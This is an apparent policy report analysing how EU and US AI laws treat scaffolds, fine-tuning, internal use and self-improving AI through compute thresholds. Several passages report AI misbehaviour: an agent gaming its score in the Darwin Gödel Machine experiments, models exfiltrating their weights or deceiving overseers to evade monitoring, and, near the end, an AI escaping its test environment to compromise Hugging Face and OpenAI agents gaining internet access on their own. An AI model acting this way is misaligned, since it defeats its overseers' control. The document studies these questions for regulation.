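| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products |

Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from model providers, test their models, order a recall and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has so far relied mainly on technical talks with companies and plans to use its formal powers if talks fail.

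### Which compute counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will interpret and enforce the Act's rules on models. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, however much compute its training took. Above $10^{25}$ operations, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, which often means before training begins.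 The provider can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not that its safeguards make it safe. The Commission recommends that the provider's evidence include the model's expected use of tools.

For the $10^{25}$ threshold, a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If it privately generates 100 practice answers and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. It may leave out compute used for evaluations, for training separate reward models, and for training a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns from. It may also leave out compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments that lead researchers to a more efficient training method.

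The word "humans" could matter a lot for improvement loops. Suppose a company spends $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations on an automated search for a better architecture and then $8 \times 10^{24}$ on training a model with it. If researchers study the results and choose the design, only the training counts, and the model stays below the threshold. If a driver passes the winning design straight to the training run, no human has learnt anything, so the exclusion doesn't seem to apply, and the total of $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ is above the threshold. The Commission probably did not consider this case, and a company could try to regain the exclusion by having a researcher read the results before training starts.

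Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar case, in which a large model discovers the architecture for a smaller one. The compute that trained the large model would presumably not count either way, since the guidelines leave out the larger model even when the smaller one learns directly from its outputs.

### Fine-tuning past the one-third mark

The Commission treats anything the original provider does to its model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Anyone else who modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

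For many language models, training compute is about $6PD$, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If another company fine-tunes all of it on 6 trillion further tokens, the ratio is

$$\frac{C_{\text{mod}}}{C_{\text{orig}}} \approx \frac{6P \times 6\times10^{12}}{6P \times 15\times10^{12}} = 0.4$$

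The number of parameters cancels out, so the threshold amounts to training on a third as much data as the original training used, whatever the model's size. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models. SB 1047 instead used a fixed number of operations.

At 40%, the company becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk. It must notify the Commission and then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report incidents, but its documentation only has to cover the changes. At the 2024 price of roughly $100 million for $10^{26}$ operations, the fine-tuning would cost about $7 million. When the Commission wrote the rule, it acknowledged that few modifications were likely to be this large.

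If the company had used only 4 trillion tokens, the ratio would be 27% and it would have no duties under the model rules. But if it didn't know the original training compute and couldn't estimate it, the threshold would be a third of $10^{25}$ operations. The fine-tune would exceed that at $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so the company would be a provider.

### A scaffold that doubles success

Suppose a third company leaves the weights alone and builds a scaffold around the same model. The share of software bugs its agent fixes rises from 30% to 60%. This modification uses no training compute, so the ratio is zero.

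This is strange when measured by compute-equivalent gain. A modification that uses one-third of the original training compute brings the total to $\tfrac{4}{3}$ of the original, so any scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain above 1.33 does as much as a modification the Commission would treat as significant. Davidson and colleagues estimated gains above 5 for most of the improvements they studied. The comparison is rough because the measure assumes a model trained from scratch, but the difference between 1.33 and 5 is large.

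Although the one-third mark is only an indicator, the Commission probably couldn't find the change significant, because the change has to be in the model. The weights and architecture are unchanged, and Recital 97 treats added components as what turns a model into a system.

Under the system rules, the company does count as a provider if it sells its agent. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act has no special category for agents, but they will typically be AI systems that contain a general-purpose model. The company's duties depend on the agent's intended use. If the agent is for fixing bugs, the company normally has none, except perhaps a disclosure to the people who talk to it. If the company sold the same scaffold for border control, it would have the full set of high-risk duties, though not until December 2027.

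| What someone does with the model | Duties under the model rules | Duties under the system rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes it at 40% of the original compute | Those for systemic risk | Depend on use |
| Fine-tunes it at 27%, knowing the original compute | None | Depend on use |
| Fine-tunes it at 27%, with no way to estimate the original compute | Those for systemic risk | Depend on use |
| Builds a scaffold that doubles success at fixing bugs | None | None, or a disclosure |
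| Sells the same scaffold for border control | None | High-risk, from December 2027 |

The doubled success rate does not change any row. The European Commission advises that the evolution of an AI system has, in principle, no legal implications, except that a high-risk system may need a new assessment after a substantial modification. This makes sense for a law about uses, since an agent that gets better at fixing bugs still has the same use. It works badly if the agent also gets better at breaking into networks, because the two tasks share many skills and nobody has to declare breaking into networks as the intended use.

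### Modified models that escape

Some changes to the model itself also use too little compute to count under the one-third rule. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites an argument by Hacker and Holweg that the rule may miss knowledge editing and activation steering. Knowledge editing alters a small part of a model to replace something it has learned. Activation steering adds numbers to the model's internal calculations as it runs, to push it toward or away from some behaviour. Both can substantially change what a model does with almost no compute, and ordinary fine-tuning can too. The Dolphin version of Qwen 2, which Howard used as an example against SB 1047, took about 0.03% of the original training time, roughly a thousandth of what the one-third rule would require.

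Hacker and Holweg are right that a person who uses little compute to remove a published model's safeguards does not become its provider, but the original provider still has duties. The Commission justified the one-third threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a larger modification would change the risk. This implies that it should foresee smaller ones, and removing the safeguards from published weights is among the most foreseeable.

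The objection is stronger for models trained with fewer than $10^{25}$ operations, whose providers don't have to assess systemic risk. If someone edits such a model with few resources or puts it in a powerful scaffold, nobody has to examine the result. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, and it notes that the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This is probably the most direct way for a good scaffold to bring a model under stricter rules. But officials would have to notice the model, and the duties would fall on its provider, who may have had nothing to do with the scaffold.

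### Evaluations with scaffolds

The Act reaches scaffolds mainly through the tests it requires of the largest models. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which outside experts drafted. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, or they can show it in other ways.

The Code's safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, "and not AI systems". But its signatories accept that their risk assessments should include, as far as they can reasonably foresee, "other software into which the model may be integrated". When they evaluate a model, they must use at least state-of-the-art methods, such as scaffolding and tools, to bring out what it can do. They must match both the methods of people who might misuse the model and the model's expected use, for instance with "equivalent scaffolding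 and/or tool access". Expected use includes systems that other companies already run on similar models, if the signatory knows of them and can't rule out a similar use.

These are demanding standards. The Code defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so an automatic scaffold search like Meta-Harness arguably now belongs in every such evaluation. The Code also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and requires enough computing power for long runs. A company that tested its model only in a crude scaffold would clearly not meet these standards.

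Outsiders can check some of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published evaluations of eight developers with this part of the Code. It records, for example, flexible token limits in tests of cyberattack skills. The comparison covers only what the companies publish, while the AI Office also receives their unredacted reports.

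The Code treats automated AI research similarly. Its list of possible sources of risk includes "capabilities to automate AI research and development" and a model's ability to improve itself. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and the Code's description of it includes models "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". In its report to the AI Office, a signatory must also describe how it has used the model to develop other models, and outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

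A regulator that reads these reports will learn in outline that an improvement loop exists. But the duties concern what the model can do and whether the company judges the risk acceptable under criteria it wrote itself. Unlike the plan by Ginns and colleagues, the Code doesn't require a person to approve each change to the next model's training, and it has no specific rules for the driver.

### When a better scaffold appears after release

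Suppose a company releases a model in January after careful tests, and in March someone else publishes a scaffold that doubles the model's success at breaking into networks. The Code requires the company to keep monitoring its model after release, and suggests watching software repositories and public forums as one method. Once the company has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, it must update its report. Examples of these grounds in the Code include changes in the model's abilities through "access to additional tools" and changes in the systems that people build with it. For its most capable models, the company must also send an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

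A company that deliberately changes its own model faces stricter rules and must finish a full new assessment before offering the change to customers. It is debatable whether a new scaffold changes the model, but under the Code, copies with access to different tools count as versions of one model. This is broader than Sun and colleagues' definition, and it suggests that a major upgrade to a company's own coding agent could count as such a change.

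On paper this is better than SB 1047's yearly review, but it still leaves a delay. Even if the company noticed the stranger's scaffold on the day it came out, tests of the suggested length would take about a month. The scaffold's author has no duty to tell the company about it, and if the author keeps it private, the company may never find out. If the company has already published the model's weights, it can do little after a new assessment except note that the risk has grown.

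The Code addresses such surprises mainly by requiring a safety margin. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow for improvements after the assessment and for the chance that their tests missed something. This margin is much like the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues suggested. However, the Code doesn't fix its size, and scaffold gains have ranged from almost nothing to 40 points. A company can therefore call a small margin appropriate until someone builds a scaffold whose gains exceed it.

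So the indirect route mostly works for a closed model from a large company that takes the Code seriously. It works much less well for models with published weights, and not at all for models that are below the threshold and that the Commission hasn't designated.

### Research and internal use

The Act's duties generally begin when a company places a model on the EU market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before that point. But METR's assessment of Anthropic showed how much outsiders can learn about the pace of a company's progress from its unreleased models. These models are also the most likely to be helping with the next generation.

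Recital 97 gives mixed guidance on models used inside a company. The model duties generally don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. However, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The recital's next sentence again excludes models that companies use solely for research before release.

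"Always" could be read to cover every powerful model, including one that never leaves the laboratory. The opposite reading seems stronger in law, because the research exclusion is part of the Act's binding definition, while "always" appears only in a recital. If a model in research use isn't a general-purpose model, it can't be a general-purpose model with systemic risk. But the exclusion covers use *before* release, so it is hard to apply to a model that a company never intends to release.

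Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. The guidelines don't make clear whether this covers an unreleased model that writes training code for the next commercial one. A company that uses AI for most of its code would find it hard to call the AI inessential, but it could reply that the process is research and that its customers use only the finished product. A laboratory in California could also argue that its internal tools have never been on the EU market.

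The rules are clearer for a model that the company plans to sell. The Commission considers the model's life to begin with the main training run and expects continuous risk assessment from then on. But the full assessment and the report are due only by release. Before that, the Code requires lighter tests at times the company chooses. A model could therefore spend months working on its successor before the AI Office saw a report on it. SB 1047 would have required an assessment before a company used a model this way.

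The Act's rules for AI systems add little. A driver that a company runs for itself may well be an AI system, but Article 2 exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research and development. Improving AI is also not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### Incidents

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. But the Act defines a serious incident as something that goes wrong with an AI *system* and leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. Read literally, this definition excludes anything that goes wrong with a model on its own. The European Commission fills the gap by applying the definition to model malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to one of these harms. It also counts serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights or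 a model copying its own weights out of the company. A court might reject this reading, but it's hard to see what else the duty to report could mean.

Under the Code, once a signatory learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a security breach and ten to report a death. If an agent in someone else's scaffold shuts down part of a power grid, the model's provider has to report it. The scaffold's builder has no such duty unless the system is high-risk, although the builder will often know first and hold the logs. The Code is meant to compensate for this by having signatories tell outsiders how to report incidents to them.

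Most failures in a private improvement loop would not count as serious incidents. If an agent in a company's training loop gamed its score, as one did in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, and this weakened a safeguard in the next model, nobody outside the company would yet have been harmed. Under the Code, a "near miss" can oblige a company to update its risk assessment, but there is no deadline for reporting one. The AI Office could learn of the failure months later, in a periodic report.

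### Models that keep learning

A scaffold changes the system while the model stays fixed, but a model could also keep changing after its developer has finished testing it. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) considers models that update their own weights through everyday use. At the time, no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that could do this, although the coding company Cursor was already updating one of its models several times a day. Wilf-Townsend argues that rules like the EU's treat a model as a finished product. If every user's copy learned different things, there would be at least as many models as users. Training compute would then be a worse guide to what each copy could do, and an audit before release would describe a model that was no longer in use.

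If one user's copy of the model with 200 billion parameters learns from a million tokens a day, it uses about $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations a day. The one-third rule sets the threshold at a third of the original compute, or $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The user would become a provider after five million days, or nearly 14,000 years. Five million such users would together use that much compute in a single day.

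The European Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who has modified a model. If the copies are on the developer's servers, their learning probably counts as the developer's further work on the same model. The developer would then have to assess risks continuously, though nobody could run a month of tests on each of five million copies. If a copy is on the user's computer, the user is the one modifying it, but stays far below the threshold and has no duties as a provider, and the original developer can't see what the copy has learned.

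Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for constant monitoring of individual copies, which would threaten users' privacy, or for limits on how developers let their models change. He also asks who should be liable when an insurance agent's ordinary use slowly teaches a tool to discriminate. The EU's rules for systems handle that example better, at least for life and health insurance, where tools that set prices for individuals are on the high-risk list. Providers of those tools will have to plan for such changes when they manage the system's risks.

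Agents can also learn without changing any weights. An agent that saves notes about its mistakes, or edits its own scaffold as in *Self-Harness*, may improve every week, but it uses no additional training compute, so the one-third rule will never apply to it.

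## Computing thresholds in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, both define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations. Neither imposes duties on a developer for a model below that threshold, however good its scaffold is. In Europe, by contrast, officials can apply the stricter rules to an unusually capable model even if its training used little compute. If Congress passes the bill, it would override SB 53's rules on transparency and incident reports. New York and Illinois have comparable laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

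### Size tests for developers

Both texts count the compute used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training on the model's own scored attempts) or other significant modification by the developer. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives the wording for SB 53, and the federal wording is almost the same. A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by training in stages. If it trains a model with $7 \times 10^{25}$ operations and later adds $4 \times 10^{25}$ of reinforcement learning, the total is $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ and the result is a frontier model.

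Money then determines how much a developer has to do:

| Category | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Short transparency reports; incident reports |
| SB 53, large | Also had revenue above $500 million last year | Published safety framework; fuller reports; summaries of risks from internal use |
| FRONTIER, frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Transparency reports; incident reports |
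| FRONTIER, large | Also had revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Published safety framework; yearly outside audit; registration; summaries of risks from internal use |
| FRONTIER, very large | The same, with $5 billion and $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

A safety framework is a company's written plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, which both texts define roughly as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the California Assembly's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standard for these plans and only requires developers to explain what they do. Under the federal bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for them.

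The FRONTIER Act counts money for developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI as development spending, however the company accounts for it, so failed experiments and the salaries of people who build scaffolds would presumably count. But the Act's two money tests, on spending and sales, apply only to developers that have already trained a frontier model. A company could spend $20 billion on AI research, keep every model just below $10^{26}$ operations and have no duties under the Act. A developer must also meet both tests to leave the lowest category, so a laboratory that spends $3 billion and sells almost nothing stays there.

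### Scaffolds as "other software"

Under the FRONTIER Act, catastrophic risk doesn't include harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". SB 53 has a similar exclusion. Both exclusions derive from SB 1047, whose version depended on whether the model had contributed to the other software's *ability* to do harm. The change probably matters in a few cases. For example, if a model chooses the targets for existing malware, the malware is no more powerful, but the model has arguably contributed to the damage.

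As under SB 1047, the exclusion would rarely apply to an agent, so a developer assessing catastrophic risk has to consider what its model could do inside other people's scaffolds. Neither text specifies which scaffolds to test or how much effort to put into testing them, though the Under Secretary could add those details to the minimum requirements.

The federal bill comes closer to regulating scaffolds directly, because it covers any "substantial modification". This is a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and "adding a new feature". The developer must publish a new transparency report, including the results of its risk assessments, by the day it deploys such a change.

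A company that moved an existing model into a much better coding scaffold and sold the result would arguably have added a feature, even though the weights hadn't changed. But the change counts as substantial only if it calls for a risk assessment, and the company may not know that until it has done part of the assessment. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write criteria. One workable criterion would be a set rise in the success rate on a short list of dangerous tasks, which a company could check in a day or two before deciding whether to run the full tests.

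Only the model's developer would have this duty, so a startup that pays to use the same model would have none, even if it built a better scaffold around it. The term "substantial modification" also excludes internal scaffolds, because the bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties. A new driver that doubled the speed of a company's own research would therefore not count.

### Internal use

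Other provisions cover what a company does with its own models. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and it exempts those summaries from public records requests. The FRONTIER Act would require such summaries every three months unless the regulator agreed to another schedule. It would also require a company's framework to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally.

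The federal bill would require the largest developers, probably about five companies, to let a licensed outside organisation assess their governance, monitoring and internal use. The organisation's staff would see unredacted records and could question employees. They would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered similar subjects, but Anthropic could remove the most informative evidence before publication. Under the bill, a company might still keep such evidence from the public, but the regulator would have it.

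The rules on incidents are also better suited to an improvement loop than Europe's, which generally apply only after harm outside the company. A frontier developer would have to report within 72 hours if it lost control of a model, or if a model deceived it to get around monitoring in a way that raised catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. The report would have to state whether the incident involved internal use. The developer probably wouldn't have to report an agent that gamed its score unless the agent had also misled the people watching it.

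These duties all concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines with a list that covers weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and other crimes, and models that evade control. The list does not include faster AI research, so a company whose models had doubled its pace of progress would not have to report the speed-up unless it could foresee it contributing to one of the listed harms. The duties also apply only to frontier models, so they do not cover internal use of a model below $10^{26}$ operations, even at a company that the law otherwise covers.

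### Experiments and synthetic data

Compute thresholds usually leave out the experiments that lead to a model, and those in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act almost certainly do too. If an agent trains 500 small models to find a better training method and then deletes them, each is a separate model with its own compute total.

Synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for another to learn from, is a harder case. In reinforcement learning a model generates attempts as part of its training, so those operations probably count. But a company could instead have agents write the same solutions in advance, save the good ones and fine-tune on them later. Take a model with $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations of original training and $1 \times 10^{25}$ of fine-tuning, on data that took $5 \times 10^{25}$ to generate. The total is

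$$C = (6 + 1 + 5) \times 10^{25} = 1.2 \times 10^{26}$$

if the generation counts, and $7 \times 10^{25}$ if it doesn't. The European Commission would count it, but the American definitions don't mention it. A regulator could point out that the definitions only list what the total "includes", which leaves room for more, but a company's lawyers would reply that writing a textbook isn't training the student.

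Under SB 53, a model built on downloaded weights could also be a frontier model with no frontier developer. Suppose a company takes published weights that someone else trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations and adds $2 \times 10^{25}$ of its own. The total passes the threshold of $10^{26}$, but a person is a frontier developer only if that person used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The company used a fifth of that amount, and the original developer also used less than the threshold. The federal bill drops the phrase that causes this problem, but doesn't make clear whether the earlier developer's compute counts toward the later developer's total.

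### A scaffold worth five times the compute

Suppose a company trains a model with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and builds a scaffold whose compute-equivalent gain (the factor by which training compute would have to grow for the same improvement) is 5. On the tasks used to measure the gain, the agent performs like a model trained with

$$5 \times 3 \times 10^{25} = 1.5 \times 10^{26}$$

operations, half as much again as the threshold. Any gain above 3.3 would have taken it past the line. In law the figure is still $3 \times 10^{25}$, because running a scaffold isn't training. The company has no duties under either text, even if it earns billions. The rule on new features doesn't help, since it applies only to models that are already frontier models.

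Now suppose the company trains the model on the scaffold's most successful runs until the model can do the same work without the scaffold. If that training takes $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the total reaches $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ and the company becomes a frontier developer, though its customers might notice no difference. If the training takes only $1 \times 10^{25}$, the company still has no duties.

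A law that multiplied training compute by the gain would lose most of what makes compute attractive as a test. The same scaffold might give a gain of 5 on software bugs and 1.2 on chemistry questions, and the company would know neither figure until it had built the scaffold. Someone else's scaffold could also turn an exempt model into a frontier model months after release. Setting a lower threshold to allow for scaffolds would be simpler. To include every model that a fivefold gain could lift to the level of $10^{26}$, the threshold would have to be $2 \times 10^{25}$. The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ allows for a tenfold gain.

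### Kaplan's figures

Better training methods have the same effect as a good scaffold, and there is now direct evidence of this. In December, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reported that most of the year's Claude releases used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) led with the same figure. Many of the models used "considerably less", according to the statement as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The total includes reinforcement learning, so SB 53's counting method would not raise it.

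Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought that the Mythos and Fable models could well be above the line. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer and has to publish a framework, but the framework and transparency reports need only cover its frontier models. A Claude model that used $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations could write much of the code for its successor without any of these duties applying to it. Anthropic already publishes more than the law requires. A less forthcoming competitor that matched those models without ever crossing the line would have no duties as a company either.

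*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the research group Institute for Law and AI, explains why lawmakers chose $10^{26}$ operations. When the threshold first came into use, the most capable models had taken $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations or fewer, so any model above it would have unknown capabilities. Kaplan's figures show that companies can now reach unknown capabilities without crossing the threshold.

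They also weaken a familiar argument for compute thresholds, that outsiders can check them. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. A few days earlier David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected to a proposed threshold of $10^{25}$. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models took around $10^{27}$ operations, a hundred times more, and that the rule could burden small developers while giving richer ones an edge. For most of the year's Claude models, the gap was less than tenfold. Sacks may still be right about small developers, because cheaper chips bring more of them over any fixed threshold each year. But a law can spare them with a revenue or spending test instead of a high compute threshold.

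### A threshold that can only rise

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could not lower the compute threshold or the money thresholds, even if $10^{26}$ is now too high. The Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" them, and must consider at least every two years whether an increase is warranted.

This fits badly with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary is supposed to choose the level that best takes in the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, with "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" in mind. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a company could match today's $10^{26}$ model with only

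$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. The Under Secretary would have to take account of that and could do nothing about it. The sponsors presumably wanted to assure small companies that no official could later sweep them in. The spending tests already do much of that work for the heavier duties.

Only California's legislature can raise or lower the state's threshold. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions. It must also align them with any federal definition, as far as the law's purpose allows. If Congress made $10^{26}$ a permanent minimum, the department would therefore have a reason to recommend the same number.

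A federal regulator would also find it hard to solve the problem by interpreting the statute broadly. The Institute for Law and AI points to *Loper Bright*, the 2024 case in which the Supreme Court ended deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An agency that wanted to count agents' experiments as training compute would now have to persuade a court without that deference. Even if the statute clearly allowed the agency to update the compute threshold, it might not let the agency consider anything other than compute. An ordinary change to a federal regulation also takes from several months to several years.

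In the 1990s, American export rules defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the government had to keep raising it to avoid hurting its own computer industry. Eventually the measure stopped making sense, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Computing thresholds for AI probably have to come down instead, at least until cheap computing power matters more than better methods.

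### The case for counting operations

Lawmakers keep choosing compute despite these faults partly because a company can estimate it before training starts, from the size of the model and the amount of data, and so knows its duties early enough to prepare. Two competent engineers with the same records would also agree on the count, and training compute tends to rise with capability. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on the expert report behind SB 53, adds that thresholds keep a law narrow and proportionate, but warns that numerical thresholds go out of date.

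The institute's longer paper compares compute with alternatives such as defining frontier models by what they can do. An early version of SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with $10^{26}$ operations in 2024, but the legislature replaced that clause with the $100 million minimum cost. A capability test stays relevant as methods improve, but nobody can apply it until the model exists, and good benchmarks are hard to make. The law would also have to specify which scaffold to use, because the model in the example above might meet the 2024 standard in its good scaffold but not in a plain one.

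A definition based on risk would be better targeted, since it could exempt a capable model that was demonstrably harmless, but risk is even harder to measure than capability. Another option is novelty. Under American chemicals law, regulators keep a list of known substances and require a licence for anything new. An AI law could similarly apply to models until regulators understood them. Novelty is the only alternative that could naturally cover scaffolds, since a powerful new scaffold can make a familiar model behave in unfamiliar ways. Someone would still have to decide when that had happened, and would probably fall back on capability tests. The number of users, which the EU also considers, gives some indication of how widely a fault could spread, but it doesn't help in assessing a driver that runs inside one laboratory.

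OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before later training. Laboratories would agree on a limit and not cross it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss would reflect improvements in pretraining methods, which a count of operations misses. But Kaplan objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. Loss also leaves out scaffolds.

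Compute is more practical than any of these measures for deciding which developers to examine first, but SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also use it to exclude developers below the threshold from examination altogether. Letting officials designate individual models below the threshold, as the European Commission can, would fix much of this problem, though they would need a way to learn about models whose developers don't have to report to them.

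### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have regulation start with the company instead of the model. They argue that much of the danger at the frontier comes from how a company behaves, including how well it guards its weights, what it does with unreleased models and which research methods it is developing. A law about finished models addresses these only indirectly. Better methods also change the link between compute and capability, and the companies with the largest research budgets are likely to be among the first to use them. Those companies can afford to comply, and they know their spending before any training run begins. Banking supervisors similarly examine the bank and its controls as well as its individual loans.

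Lawmakers have taken up part of this. The FRONTIER Act's outside assessors would look at governance as well as models, and its heavier duties depend on spending, although they apply only to companies with a model that meets the $10^{26}$-operation threshold. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The foundation worries that developers will face a different definition in every state. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a proposed California ballot measure that would create a commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", defined by the scale of their research in the state. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's SB 27, from December 2026, combines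 research spending above $1 billion a year with a lower compute threshold of $10^{25}$ operations.

The table shows how the approaches differ for four imaginary developers. The last column assumes a law that covers any company spending at least $1 billion a year on AI research.

| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Spending test alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $12 billion a year; every model below $10^{26}$ | No duties | No duties | Covered |
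| Spends $300 million; earns $20 million; one model at $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ | Lowest category | Lowest category | Not covered |
| Carmaker that spends $2 billion on driver-assistance AI | No duties | No duties | Covered |
| Ten people with downloaded weights and a good scaffold | No duties | No duties | Not covered |

The spending test works best for the first developer, roughly the kind of company that Kaplan's figures make plausible. It would also count the experiments and synthetic data that the other laws probably ignore, and companies already have the spending records. The test would clearly be wrong to cover the carmaker, but SB 27's low compute threshold would prevent this if the carmaker's models were small or specialised. The second developer would not be covered, because a spending threshold high enough to exclude small firms will also exclude a few that train a very large model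 cheaply.

The standard objection to company-based rules is that they don't cover a group of ten people. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run cost about $22,000, so a $1 billion test would miss it by a factor of 45,000. If a small group can turn public weights into a dangerous agent for that amount, a law that covers only a handful of giant companies seems to leave out the people it should reach.

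That gap is real, but thresholds on models leave out the same ten people, so it's a poor reason to prefer them. A spending test low enough to include them would also cover many thousands of ordinary software businesses. The governor's office has recommended baseline standards for all AI companies in California in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but these would presumably have to be light if they applied to everyone. Company-based rules can help indirectly by requiring the company that trained the weights to test them with strong scaffolds before publishing them, but not if the weights came from a developer abroad or one that spent too little to be covered.

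How much the gap matters depends on the danger. A small group with a good scaffold may be able to break into a network, and criminal law is still the main legal response to that. The same group would struggle to build the next frontier model, because testing new training methods at a useful scale takes far more computing power than ten people can usually afford. Improvement loops that lead to more powerful models will probably run mostly at large companies, at least while experiments stay expensive.

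## Bills in Congress against self-improving AI

The FRONTIER Act would make large developers assess and report on their models, but it would not stop them from running improvement loops. Three other federal proposals from 2026 deal more directly with AI that improves AI, and none had become law by early December. Sponsors of two of them cite a July incident in which an AI system broke out of its test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI had gained internet access on their own and sent each other tens of thousands of messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

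### What each proposal regulates

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September (S. 5493 in the Senate). Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to send the department their plans before development and get its approval before public release.

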